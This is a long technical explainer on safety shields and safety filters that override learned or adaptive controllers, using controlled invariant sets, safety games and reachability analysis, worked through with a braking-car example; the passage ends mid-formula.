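# Safety shields for online control: invariant sets as certificates for learned and adaptive controllers

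## What is a safety shield, and when does it step in?

A safety shield sits between a controller and the machine it controls. At every step, the controller proposes an action, and the shield uses a model of the machine to check whether the machine could still stay safe afterwards. If it could, the shield lets the proposed action through; otherwise, it substitutes another. The action that reaches the machine is called the executed action. Engineers build shields for controllers that nobody can fully verify, such as neural networks that learn by trial and error, control software that adapts while it runs, and human pilots. The safety proof covers the shield and the machine, so it holds whatever the controller proposes.

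### The control loop

Take a car driving straight towards a wall. Its *state* is whatever one must know to predict its motion, which here means its distance from the wall and its speed. Twice a second an onboard computer reads the state and outputs an *action*, here an acceleration, with negative values for braking. A rule that assigns an action to each state is a *policy*; control engineers call it a controller or a control law. The car's next state also depends on things that the computer does not choose, such as a gust of wind or worn brake pads, and these go under the name of *disturbance*. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field, write the model as a function f that links one step to the next:

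xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, dₖ)

Here x is the state, u the action and d the disturbance, each at step k. The states that must never occur form the *failure set*. For the car, these are the states in which its distance from the wall is zero.

Failure can be unavoidable even from a state outside the failure set. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no action can prevent the crash. In the running case, suppose full braking reduces the car's speed by 5 metres per second every second. The car then needs v²/10 metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second, or 40 metres from a speed of 20. With only 30 metres left at that speed, a crash is unavoidable. A shield therefore has to act while braking can still prevent the crash.

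Many of the controllers that need a shield come from *reinforcement learning*, in which an algorithm tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and adjusts its policy to increase the total reward. The problem is usually modelled as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability distribution over the next state for every pair of state and action, and a reward for every transition. "Markov" means that the distribution depends only on the present state and action, not on how the system got there. The probabilities represent the effects of disturbances. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a delivery drone in a south-west wind: from one spot, the command "north" moves it north with probability p and blows it into a building with probability 1 − p. The learning algorithm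 doesn't know p at first and has to learn about it by acting, so some of the actions it tries will be bad.

### Why a penalty for crashing is not enough

Attaching a large negative reward to the failure set does not rule out crashes, because the algorithm maximises average reward, and a policy that occasionally crashes can still have the highest average. Suppose that a fast approach to the wall earns one extra point per run and a crash loses 1,000 points. If the fast approach crashes once in 10,000 runs, crashes reduce its average by only a tenth of a point per run, so it still scores higher than a slow approach. Raising the penalty to 100,000 points makes this fast approach score lower, but one that crashes once in a million runs would still score higher. The learner must also experience some crashes, on the road or in a simulator, before the penalty can affect its policy. Hobbs and colleagues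 add that safety rewards are hard to weight properly and provide no guarantees in operation.

A more careful approach separates safety from the reward. A *constrained* Markov decision process has a second signal, called a cost, and a limit on the expected total cost. If each crash has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.01, a policy that crashes in one run out of a hundred satisfies the constraint. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this kind of constraint and states explicitly that it does not bound the cost of every run. The paper also proves a safety theorem that holds "with high probability", but that probability is over the randomness of learning, and the theorem still limits only the average cost.

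If the limit on the average cost is set to zero, runs with a positive cost must in theory have probability zero, because the cost is never negative. In practice, the learner can only estimate the average from a finite number of runs, and a thousand runs without a crash are compatible with a crash rate of one in ten thousand. According to *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), it is typically impossible in deep reinforcement learning (the kind that uses neural networks) to guarantee that the agent never violates a constraint during training. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) distinguishes limits on an expected cost from stricter limits, and it cites methods for each. The stricter ones limit the probability of a violation, apply in every state, or hold with probability one. They bring the training target closer to what safety requires.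 A shield instead changes which actions reach the car, whatever the training target was.

Engineers can also verify the controller itself and omit the shield, which can work if the controller is small and never changes. But a controller that keeps learning while it runs changes with every update, so a proof about one version does not cover the next. Testing each version is not enough either. Hobbs and colleagues note that commercial aviation reserves "extremely improbable" for failures that occur about once in a billion flight hours. No test campaign between two software updates comes near that many hours. Hobbs and colleagues argue that with a shield, safety verification does not get harder as the main controller grows more complex, and engineers do not have to repeat it when that controller changes. They do not think a shield makes every controller acceptable, however, because it adds to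 engineers' confidence in the main controller and does not replace it.

### Monitor, fallback and rule of intervention

*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) divides a typical safety shield into three parts. A monitor computes a safety margin from the state and usually the proposed action, a fallback policy supplies safe actions, and an intervention mechanism determines when and how the fallback takes effect.

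In the car, the fallback is full braking. The monitor can compute its margin by predicting the car's state half a second ahead and subtracting the stopping distance from the distance left to the wall. Suppose the car is 52 metres from the wall, travelling at 20 metres per second, and the controller proposes to hold that speed. Half a second later, the car would have 42 metres left and need 40 to stop. The margin is 2 metres, so the shield allows the proposal. If the controller instead proposes to accelerate by 2 metres per second squared, then half a second later the car would be travelling at 21 metres per second, with 41.75 metres left and 44.1 needed to stop. The margin is negative, so the shield discards the proposal and brakes. A passenger would see nothing wrong at that moment, because the road ahead would still be clear for more than 50 metres.

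Designers can choose how strongly a shield intervenes. Full braking is more than necessary here, since an acceleration of 0.9 metres per second squared would still have passed the test, and a gentler shield would have reduced the proposed acceleration to about that value. Hobbs and colleagues include this preference in their definition, under which the executed action should enforce safety first and then stay as close as possible to the proposed one. Hsu and colleagues describe the ideal as a "perfect" filter that overrides only actions that would take the system immediately out of the *maximal safe set*, the set of all states from which some policy can keep it safe forever. A shield close to this ideal is *permissive*. One that brakes at 200 metres is also safe, but *conservative*, and the extreme case is a robot that never moves. Checking a single step ahead can keep the system safe indefinitely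 only because the states that pass the test form an invariant set, one that the fallback never leaves.

The shield has to do all of this on time. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned systems that act in the physical world, lists three practical requirements for a filter: it must meet the control deadline, use fresh estimates of the state and have a feasible alternative to offer. If the car's shield takes a full second to check a decision due in half a second, its result applies to a position the car has already left.

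### Before the controller or after it

A shield can be placed in one of two positions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard account of both.

In the first arrangement, called *preemptive* shielding or pre-shielding, the shield removes the unsafe actions before the controller chooses and gives it a list of the rest. If the car can accelerate, hold its speed or brake, then in the state above the list contains only "hold" and "brake", and the learning algorithm chooses between them. One can describe the result as a new Markov decision process without the unsafe actions. The learning algorithm must be able to accept such a list, and Könighofer and colleagues note that several common ones have "masked" versions that do. Where no masked version exists, pre-shielding can be hard to integrate.

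In the second arrangement, called *post-posed* shielding or post-shielding, the controller chooses freely and the shield corrects the choice if it is unsafe, as in the braking example. This works with almost any controller, including one that is already trained or was not designed for a shield. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the controller rank actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one.

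Post-shielding raises a question of bookkeeping. The car proposed to accelerate, the shield braked, and a reward arrived: to which action does it belong? Alshiekh and colleagues consider two answers. The learner can enter a punishment for the rejected proposal, which teaches it to avoid such proposals without any real crash, though nothing ensures that they disappear from the final policy. Or it can credit the rejected proposal with the reward that the replacement earned, in which case it has no reason to stop making it. Either way the shield must stay on after training ends. A learner that has spent its whole training behind a shield may never have had to learn to brake. (Overrides also affect how fast and how well a controller learns, sometimes for the better.)

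### Where the idea comes from

The oldest of the four works usually cited in the idea's history is Ramadge and Wonham's *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987), which does not involve learning. It studies systems that move from event to event, such as a production line, and a supervisor that restricts them. The supervisor can forbid controllable events but not uncontrollable ones. In traffic, "the car pulls out" would be controllable and "a pedestrian steps off the kerb" would not. Ramadge and Wonham treated the permitted behaviours as a formal language, a set of event sequences, and reduced the question of whether a supervisor exists to finding the largest controllable language inside the legal one. Because they sought the largest such language, their theory already required the supervisor to be permissive. Könighofer and colleagues note that shielding can be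 seen as a case of this theory, with the shield as the high-level controller that disables some of the learner's actions.

Software engineers arrived at a similar design while working on reliability. Crenshaw (2008) summarises Lui Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* as describing an architecture that switches between a high-assurance and a high-performance control subsystem. This is called the Simplex architecture. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting routine but cannot verify a fast one. They run the fast one inside a wrapper that lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any. When it finishes, a quick pass through the list checks the order. If the check fails or the time runs out, the slow routine sorts the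 list. The combined program is provably correct no matter what does the fast sorting, which Sha remarks could even be a person.

Unlike the output of a sorting program, a control command often cannot be checked for correctness. Sha instead uses a weaker test, which accepts a command if the state that follows it still lies within the region where the simple controller can take over. He cites the Boeing 777, whose modern control software should keep the aircraft within the stability envelope of a secondary controller based on the older 747's control laws. The argument holds only if faults in the complex part do not corrupt the simple part, and the simple part runs on time and works correctly under all the faults that the designers have assumed.

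*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced shields under that name, for hardware designs too complex to verify. Its innovation was to have an algorithm build the shield from a short list of critical properties. In the paper's example, traffic lights control the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The lights must never both be green, and both must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches. The resulting shield takes two lines of logic. The highway gets green only if the design requests it and no emergency vehicle is near. The farm road gets green only if the same conditions hold for it and the design has not requested green for the highway. The rest of the design's behavior, including how it handles pedestrians and the weather, is unchanged. The paper requires a shield to enforce the properties (correctness) and to alter the design's output only when necessary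 (minimum interference). It suggests certifying the shield, or the algorithm that builds it, instead of the design. If a third property requires an all-red phase before green switches from one road to the other, the shield must also remember what came before.

Alshiekh and colleagues then brought the construction to reinforcement learning in a 2018 AAAI conference paper. They compute the shield in advance from a safety specification and a coarse model of the environment, by solving a game in which the environment makes the worst possible moves. For example, a water tank holds 100 litres, water may flow in at up to 2 litres per second, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres if none flows out.

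### "Shield" and "safety filter"

Control theorists developed much the same device in parallel and mostly call it a safety filter, a metaphor from signal processing. In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021), the filter receives a desired control signal and either applies it to the car or modifies it in real time. Hsu and colleagues define a safety filter as an automatic process that monitors a system at runtime and, when necessary, modifies its intended action to prevent a catastrophic failure, a definition that also fits a shield.

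"Shield" and "safety filter" differ mainly in how two research communities use them. According to *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026), "shield" in formal methods may mean specifically a controller that an algorithm has derived from a specification in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "always" and "until". Such work tends to assume finitely many states. Safety filters usually deal with continuous quantities, such as position and speed, and make small corrections to a signal, but researchers have built shields for continuous systems too. Aerospace engineers use a third name, run time assurance, and Hobbs and colleagues list many more, including sandboxing, active safety and emergency braking. They remark that people have frequently reinvented the idea. Hsu and colleagues make the same complaint about related frameworks, and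 wrote their review partly to stop the reinvention.

### Safe according to the model

Every guarantee of this kind depends on a model and a specification. In the earlier example, the car is 52 metres from the wall and travelling at 20 metres per second. If the road is wet, full braking takes off only 4 metres per second each second instead of 5. The shield's margins are correct for a dry road, so it still approves holding the speed. Half a second later, with 42 metres left, it rejects any further delay and brakes. The car needs 50 metres to stop on the wet road, so it hits the wall at 8 metres per second.

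A designer who expects rain can put the weaker brakes into the model as the worst case. The shield will then brake earlier in all weathers, and the guarantee will cover wet roads but still not ice. Hsu and colleagues use this point to answer the common objection that safety guarantees promise an impossible "absolute safety". They describe a guarantee as a statement of the conditions under which a system will not suffer a specified class of failures. The car industry calls such a set of conditions an *operational design domain*, and the proof does not cover what happens outside it. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues solve, for example, a play counts as a win for the shield if the environment behaves in a way that the model rules out, whatever happens to the system.

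The specification can also fall short. A failure set that contains the wall but no cyclists does not protect cyclists. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can ensure that the system never reaches a state the model labels "collision", but cannot ensure that a vision system has classified an object correctly. A model learned from data adds another danger, which *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with a robot near a hidden obstacle. If the robot's internal state loses track of the obstacle, the model may predict a clear path and the planner may select it, and a shield that relied on the same model would allow the move.

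The need for a model is also the main practical obstacle. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes shielding as well established but little used in reinforcement learning, because building a probabilistic model of the environment takes expertise in formal methods and a lot of engineering. The paper provides a more convenient version of Tempest, a tool for building shields, and ready-made models for a family of small grid worlds, but someone still has to write the model for a car on a real road.

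## Why does an invariant set certify a controller that nobody has verified?

The car's shield needs to look only one step ahead because the states it accepts form an *invariant* set, meaning that a car in the set stays in it under full braking. Such a set is a *certificate*, an object that anyone can check and that, if valid, implies a safety property under stated assumptions.

### Invariance with and without a fixed controller

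Suppose the controller is fixed, so that each state determines the next. A set S is *forward invariant* (also called "positively invariant") if, for every state in S, the next state is also in S. This property depends on the controller, so a software update can make it false.

In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) prove safety by starting from a region of initial states and computing, step by step, regions that enclose every state the system could have reached. If the region at one step fits inside the region at the step before, the system can never leave the regions already computed. It is then safe forever, provided that none of those regions contains an unsafe state. If the check fails, the algorithm changes some of the controller's actions and tries again. The resulting proof applies only to the repaired controller.

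A shield needs a set that does not depend on the controller. S is *controlled invariant* if some available action keeps the system in it from each of its states. With U for the set of available actions, the condition is:

for every x ∈ S there is a u ∈ U such that f(x, u) ∈ S

This condition describes the machine, with its brakes and its engine, and leaves open which action any controller would choose.

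If there are disturbances, the action has to work against all of them. S is *robustly controlled invariant* if:

for every x ∈ S there is a u ∈ U such that, for every w ∈ W, f(x, u, w) ∈ S

The letter w now stands for the disturbance, because the car example needs d for distance, and W is the set of disturbances that the designer considers possible. *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control* (Bertsekas, 1972) showed that a controller can keep an uncertain system in a given region forever, from every starting point in the region, exactly when this condition holds. The result requires knowing which disturbances are possible but not how probable they are. In the paper, W can also depend on the state and the action, so that a faster car may face stronger gusts.

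The order of "some action" and "every disturbance" matters. Suppose a boat must hold its exact spot while its engine and a wave each move it one metre left or right every second. A helmsman who sees each wave before choosing can always cancel it, but one who has to choose first may end up two metres off. The definition puts the action first, so the controller must choose without seeing the disturbance. In continuous time both act at once, so the definition must also specify what information each can use. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Derajić (2026) lets the disturbance react instantly to the control but not anticipate it. This is the cautious choice, since a proof that covers disturbances that can react to the control also covers those that have less information.

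If two sets are controlled invariant, so is their union, because each state can keep the action that already worked for it. The union of all controlled invariant sets that avoid failure is therefore the largest such set, called the maximal safe set. It has another name in viability theory, which the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed for systems that can move in several ways and only have to stay within their constraints. Aubin and Cellina (1982), in *Differential Inclusions and Viability Theory*, had in mind economies and evolving populations, which have no controller with a goal. Frankowska and Quincampoix (1990), in *Viability Kernels of Differential Inclusions with Constraints*, equate a viability domain with a controlled invariant set and call the largest closed one inside the constraints the *viability kernel*. They note that the kernel may be empty. For example, it is empty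 for a glider in still air that must never touch the ground, because every state eventually leads to a landing whatever a shield does.

### The argument, premise by premise

The safety proof for a shielded system has four premises:

1. The system starts in S.
2. S contains no failure state.
3. From every state in S, some available action keeps the next state in S, whatever disturbance from W occurs.
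4. At every step, the shield executes only an action of this kind.

The proof is by induction on the number of steps. The system is in S at step 0. Suppose it is in S at step k. Then at least one action keeps it there, the shield executes such an action, and the system is in S at step k + 1. So it is in S at every step, and since S contains no failure state, it never fails.

This proof does not depend on the controller's proposal. The proposal can influence which safe action the shield executes, and so where in S the system goes, but the proof holds for any safe action. The controller can therefore be a partly trained neural network or a random number generator. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) states that the filtered system stays in the maximal safe set whatever sequence of policies a reinforcement learning algorithm produces.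 The theorem assumes that every training run starts in that set, that the system's behaviour does not change over time, and that a perfect filter, in Hsu and colleagues' sense, exists.

Two further results in Bertsekas's paper explain why a shield can be simple and still permit many controllers. First, if some control law can keep the system in a region forever, even a time-varying one, then a law that depends only on the present state can do so too. A shield therefore doesn't need to track time or remember past states, as long as the present state contains everything relevant. Second, the solution to his problem is a set of control laws, from which the designer may choose one for its other merits, and under a shield the learner makes that choice instead.

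### The braking car

Let d be the car's distance from a line painted ten centimetres in front of the wall, v its speed towards the wall and b its maximum braking. Only d < 0 counts as failure, so the car may stop exactly on the line. Derajić uses the same convention, in which zero means that the robot has no margin left, not that it has touched something.

The car needs v²/(2b) to stop, so the candidate for S is the set of states with

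d ≥ v²/(2b)

To see that the set is controlled invariant, follow a car that brakes fully for τ seconds. Its speed falls to v − bτ, and the distance left is d − vτ + bτ²/2. The new stopping distance is (v − bτ)²/(2b), which works out as v²/(2b) − vτ + bτ²/2. Both distances have shrunk by the same amount, so the margin between them is exactly what it was before. If the car stops before the τ seconds are over, it stays where it is and again keeps its margin. Full braking therefore keeps every state of S in S. Derajić works through the same example for a robot and shows that the set is also the largest possible, since outside it no permitted action can stop the robot soon enough. (A robot moving away from the wall is safe at any distance.)

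Now take b = 5 m/s², a speed of 20 m/s and a distance of 42 m, with a computer that makes a decision every tenth of a second. Three possible proposals lead to these results:

| Proposed action | Speed after 0.1 s | Distance left | Distance needed to stop | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 19.5 m/s | 40.03 m | 38.03 m | allows it |
| Coast at constant speed | 20.0 m/s | 40.00 m | 40.00 m | allows it |
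| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 20.2 m/s | 39.99 m | 40.80 m | overrides it |

Coasting passes the test but leaves a margin of zero. If the controller then proposes to coast again, the car would have 38 m left and need 40 m to stop, so the shield brakes. After that, only full braking passes, because anything gentler would make the margin negative. The car stops on the painted line four seconds later.

A car 30 m from the wall and moving at 20 m/s will still hit it at about 10 m/s two seconds later, even if it brakes as hard as it can. Roboticists call states like this, where a crash is already unavoidable, *inevitable collision states*.

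### What breaks when a premise fails

*The start lies outside the set.* If someone switches the shield on when the car is already at 30 m and 20 m/s, the induction has no base case. The car will crash, but braking is still worthwhile because it halves the impact speed.

*The set contains failures.* Invariance alone does not make a set safe. The set of all possible states is always invariant, and it includes crashes. A more realistic mistake is to measure d from a camera mounted two metres behind the front bumper. The calculation above does not change and the set remains invariant in the model, but the real car hits the wall while d is still positive. Failures can also occur between two decisions. A robot arm might swing through an obstacle and be clear of it before the next decision. This cannot happen with the car, because it only gets closer to the wall during a step, so its final position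 is the closest. For other systems, the designer has to check the whole path. In the test used by Kresse and colleagues, an action passes only if every state visited during the step avoids the unsafe region and the final state is not one they have already proved hopeless.

*Some state in the set has no safe action.* The most obvious shield has this flaw. It blocks only actions that would make the car hit the wall at the next step, so it accepts every state with d ≥ 0. At 20 m/s and 3 m from the line, it lets the car coast because the car will still have 1 m left. From there, even full braking carries the car almost 2 m further in the next 0.1 s, so the shield has no acceptable action left. Kresse and colleagues raise this problem against methods that repair a controller one step at a time.

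*The shield does not control what gets executed.* Suppose the car is 40 m from the wall, moving at 20 m/s, and the shield's braking command takes effect a tenth of a second late. The car coasts two metres in that time and hits the wall at more than 4 m/s, even though the set and the shield's decision were both correct. A second program with access to the accelerator, or a driver who can turn the shield off, can cause the same failure.

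All four premises also describe a model, so the proof can fail for the real system if W omits a gust, just as it failed on the wet road.

### Checking only the edge

In continuous time a designer can get away with checking less. A system that moves without jumps cannot leave a closed set without passing through its boundary, so what happens deep inside does not matter. The mathematician Mitio Nagumo turned this into a theorem in 1942. According to Ghorbal and Sogokon (2020), in *Characterizing Positively Invariant Sets*, it was the first condition for forward invariance that is both necessary and sufficient and does not require solving the equations of motion, and numerous mathematicians later found it again independently. The condition is that at every point on the boundary, the system's velocity points into the set or runs along its edge. If the set consists of the states with g(x) ≤ 0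 for some smooth function g, and the system moves according to ẋ = f(x), this becomes

∇g(x) · f(x) ≤ 0 wherever g(x) = 0

The left side is the rate at which g changes as the system moves. For the car, g = v²/(2b) − d. With acceleration a, the speed changes at rate a and the distance at rate −v, so g changes at rate v(a + b)/b. On the boundary this rate must not be positive, so while the car is moving, the only allowed acceleration is a = −b, which is full braking. The rate is then zero, and the state moves along the boundary until the car stops. Away from the boundary, the theorem does not restrict the acceleration.

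Ghorbal and Sogokon point out that the formula requires the gradient ∇g to be nonzero on the boundary. For example, the set x² ≤ 0 contains only the point x = 0. The gradient of x² is zero there, so the inequality holds for every system, including one that moves right at constant speed and leaves the set immediately. Sets with corners, which arise when a designer combines several constraints, need similar care.

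Nagumo's theorem concerns systems with only one velocity at each point. Aubin and Cellina give a version for systems with a choice of velocities, which an engine and brakes provide. Under some regularity conditions, a set is controlled invariant in continuous time if at least one available velocity at each of its points satisfies Nagumo's condition. This connects Nagumo's result to shields. *Set invariance in control* (Blanchini, 1999) surveys the control literature on these sets, with applications from constrained control to robustness analysis and optimisation.

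The induction also has a counterpart in continuous time, where there is no "next" moment to step to. Ghorbal and Sogokon use *real induction*, which requires showing that the system is in S at time zero, that whenever it is in S it stays there for at least a short while, and that if it has been in S at every moment before a given time, it is in S at that time too. Together, these conditions rule out a first exit from S.

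A shield that runs on a computer cannot rely on the boundary check alone, because the car keeps moving between decisions. At 20 m/s with 41 m left, the car is one metre inside the set, so it may coast under the continuous theorem. A tenth of a second later, it has 39 m left and needs 40 m to stop. The discrete definition therefore requires a safe action at every state in the set, and the shield must check the state each action leads to.

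A car that moves along the boundary also has no margin for error, because it will cross the boundary if its brakes are even slightly weaker than b. Livesay (2025) studies a stricter kind of invariance, for systems with small additive perturbations, and shows that it corresponds to a narrower set of permitted directions, those that still lead into the set after a slight change. This excludes motion along the boundary. For the car, the practical equivalent is to plan with slightly less braking than it has.

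### What makes the certificate local

The certificate for the car covers only the states with d ≥ v²/(2b), and only its operational design domain: here a straight dry road, a wall that stands still and brakes that deliver 5 m/s². Such a certificate is *local*. (If the braking limit changes while the car is in use, the set has to change with it, which is a problem in its own right.)

Under those conditions, the designer does not need the largest safe set. Planning for the wet road's 4 m/s² gives the smaller set d ≥ v²/8, which requires 50 m at 20 m/s instead of 40 m. On a dry road, this set lies inside the maximal safe set. It is also controlled invariant, because a car that can brake at 5 m/s² can also brake at 4 m/s², so the same induction applies. A proposal that leads out of the smaller set may still be safe, but once the car leaves the maximal safe set, no controller can guarantee safety.

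Shrinking the set further can leave only the states in which the car stands still in front of the line. This set is also controlled invariant, but a car kept inside it never moves. Derajić mentions a milder restriction in motion planning, where the planner may move the robot but must end every short plan with the robot at rest. This is safe in a static environment, but the robot has to be ready to stop even when the way ahead is clear.

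Not every subset of the maximal safe set is invariant. For example, the states in which the car travels at exactly 20 m/s and is between 40 and 100 m from the line all belong to the maximal safe set. But the car leaves this smaller set at once if it brakes, and within three seconds if it holds its speed. A designer who cuts down an invariant set, perhaps to make it easier to store, therefore has to prove invariance again for what remains. Finding and checking invariant sets is a large subject, and the braking car is one of the few cases that a person can solve by hand.

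### Never leaving, settling down and coming back

Engineers often prove that a controller is *stable*, but this does not prove that it is safe. Asymptotic stability, the usual goal, means that a system that starts near enough to a target stays near it and eventually settles there. Invariance means that the system never leaves a set, though it may move around inside forever. A car that drives back and forth in front of a wall all day stays in its invariant set without settling anywhere. Conversely, a parking controller may aim for a spot one metre from the wall and overshoot by two metres before it settles. That controller is stable in a model that omits the wall, but the real car hits the wall on the first overshoot.

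The two ideas share a tool, the *Lyapunov function*, which is an energy-like quantity that is smallest at the target and decreases as the system moves. Blanchini and Miani explain in *Set-Theoretic Methods in Control* (2008) that the states where this quantity is below any chosen level form a forward invariant set, because the quantity would have to increase for the system to leave. A stability proof that uses a Lyapunov function therefore also provides invariant sets, and any of them that contains no failure state can certify safety. Blanchini and Miani mostly do the reverse, building Lyapunov functions from sets designed for the problem.

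Bertsekas treated stability as separate from keeping the state inside the region. He observed that his problem is equivalent to minimising an objective function that is zero if the state always stays in the region and infinite if it ever leaves. A state near the edge is therefore no worse than one in the middle, which he conceded may be undesirable. For stabilisable linear systems, he showed that there are ellipsoidal regions in which a single linear controller both confines the state and makes the system asymptotically stable. A shield leaves stability to the learned controller, and the safety proof holds even if that controller drives the car in circles forever.

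A *drift condition* requires a quantity to shrink, in fact or on average, whenever it is large, which makes it a natural fit for queues. For example, a reservoir might have a mark at 3 m and a pump strong enough that water above the mark at the start of an hour is at least a centimetre lower at the end. A storm can still push the water over the mark, but the condition guarantees that it comes back, which takes at most 20 hours from 3.20 m. To set a level that the water never exceeds, the engineer must also know how far it can rise in one hour from below the mark. If it can rise at most 20 cm, the levels up to 3.20 m form an invariant set. If there is no limit to how much water a single storm can bring, the engineer cannot guarantee any maximum level, however strong the pump is.

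## How is an invariant set found and checked?

Checking an invariant set is usually easier than finding one. Few systems have a formula as simple as the braking car's, so engineers usually compute the set. They can solve a game on a finite model, calculate a safety value at every point of a grid, or search for a function that satisfies an inequality throughout a region.

### Deleting states until nothing changes

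The simplest case is a model with finitely many states. The algorithm starts with all states that are not failures and deletes every state from which no action is sure to keep the system among the states that remain. A deletion can leave other states without a safe action, so the algorithm repeats the step until a round deletes nothing. With S₀ for the set of non-failure states, each round computes

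Sₙ₊₁ = {x ∈ Sₙ : there is a u ∈ U such that f(x, u, w) ∈ Sₙ for every w ∈ W}

A coarse version of the car has distance d, measured in whole cells, and speed v from 0 to 3. At each step the speed changes by at most 1, and the distance then falls by the new speed. A negative distance is a failure, and for now there is no disturbance.

In the first round, consider a car at distance 0 with speed 2, written (0,2). Even if it brakes, it moves one cell further and fails. The same happens from (0,3) and (1,3), so the algorithm deletes all three. In the second round, (2,3) goes as well, because braking leads to the deleted state (0,2) and holding the speed leads past the line. The third round deletes nothing. The closest surviving state at speed 3 is (3,3), from which the car can brake through (1,2) and (0,1) to a stop at (0,0). The surviving states are those with

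d ≥ v(v − 1)/2

for speeds up to 3. The right-hand side is the distance the car covers while it slows down, (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1.

The invariant set determines which actions the shield permits. At speed 3, the car may hold its speed if it is at least 6 cells away, because its next state will be (3,3) or better. If it is 3, 4 or 5 cells away, it must brake.

The result is the maximal safe set of the model. A state in any safe controlled invariant set has an action that keeps the system in that set, so the algorithm never deletes it. The algorithm stops because there are finitely many states and every round except the last removes at least one.

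A disturbance makes the set smaller. If a tailwind can push a moving car one extra cell in any step, the car needs 2 cells to stop from speed 2 instead of 1, and 5 cells to stop from speed 3 instead of 3.

Computer scientists call this a *safety game* between the controller and its environment, and they call the surviving states the controller's *winning region*. Könighofer and colleagues describe the same computation as starting from the failures and spreading backwards through the graph of transitions, which takes time proportional to the size of the graph. In their drone example, one cell beside a building is eliminated immediately because the wind can blow the drone into the building whether it flies north or east. They report that current methods handle models with billions of states, partly because designers can leave out features that do not affect safety, such as the temperature or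 the drone's destination.

A real car has infinitely many states, so the designer must first divide them into cells that each contain many states. The model must include every transition possible from any state in a cell, or the proof will not hold for the car. If the cells are large, the model also contains sequences of moves that no real car could make, which makes the shield conservative. There is no general way to avoid such approximations because, as Kresse and colleagues point out, exact reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete switches.

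### Limits on acceleration and jerk

A car can avoid every wall and still injure its passengers by braking too hard. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) extends the safety game to limits on speed, acceleration and jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. The paper's models store only positions, so speed is the difference between two successive positions, acceleration depends on three and jerk on four. A limit on the k-th derivative depends on k + 1 successive positions.

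Cano and colleagues show that the game can be played on sequences of k positions instead of the more obvious k + 1, because the next position completes the sequence when the shield checks an action. They also prove that some games need all k. In their construction, the environment reveals one bit, and the system must reproduce it after passing through k − 1 identical cells. The last k − 1 positions no longer contain the bit at that point, so the shield must store k.

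With |S| positions and |A| actions, solving the game takes on the order of |S|ᵏ⁺¹·|A| operations. For a jerk limit on 10,000 positions, that is 10¹⁶ operations per action. The algorithm can skip sequences that the system cannot physically follow, which reduces the number of operations to |S|·Bᵏ·|A|, where B is the largest number of positions that can come directly before or after any one position. It can also solve the limits in order, which yields the same shield. If a pair of positions implies an unsafe speed, longer sequences that end in that pair don't need an acceleration check.

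Cano and colleagues timed the three methods on a simulated car that moves on a two-dimensional grid, using a laptop and a limit of 60 seconds. Some of their results are:

| Grid positions | Derivative limits | Storing k + 1 positions | Storing k positions | Level by level | Pruned before last level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56,991 | four | over 60 s | 48.1 s | 19.1 s | 89.7% |
| 65,461 | the same four | over 60 s | over 60 s | 24.3 s | 89.7% |
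| 65,461 | four others, with a faster car | over 60 s | over 60 s | over 60 s | 0% |
| 441 | five | 52.8 s | 8.1 s | 2.5 s | 90.0% |
| 441 | five others | 46.5 s | 5.4 s | 6.5 s | 58.7% |

Going level by level is faster when the lower limits rule out most sequences early, but the extra bookkeeping can make it slightly slower when they rule out few. The third row shows how close the limit is, even for a car with only two position coordinates.

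### The safety value function

The game sorts states into safe and unsafe. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, named after an equation from classical mechanics, also calculates how much margin each state has. Let c(x) be the margin at this moment, which is negative exactly when the state is a failure. For the car, c is simply the distance d. The *safety value function* V(x) is the smallest margin that the system will ever have if it starts at x, the controller does its best and the disturbance does its worst:

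V(x) = max over policies, min over disturbances, of the smallest c(xₖ) for k ≥ 0

The states with V(x) ≥ 0 form the maximal safe set. To compute V, a program starts with the present margin and repeatedly looks one step further ahead:

V₀(x) = c(x)

Vₙ₊₁(x) = min{ c(x), max over u ∈ U of min over w ∈ W of Vₙ(f(x, u, w)) }

On the coarse grid without wind, the value of state (2,3) starts at 2 because the car is two cells away. The first update lowers it to 0, because even with braking the car will be at distance 0 one step later. The second update lowers it to −1, where it stays. The value turns negative in the same round in which the game deleted the state.

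For the continuous car, Derajić gives the formula V = d − v²/(2b), which holds while the car approaches the line. V is the current margin d minus the braking distance v²/(2b).

When there is no formula, a solver stores V at the points of a grid and works backwards in small time steps Δt. In each step it computes

H = max over u ∈ U of min over w ∈ W of ∇V(x) · f(x, u, w)

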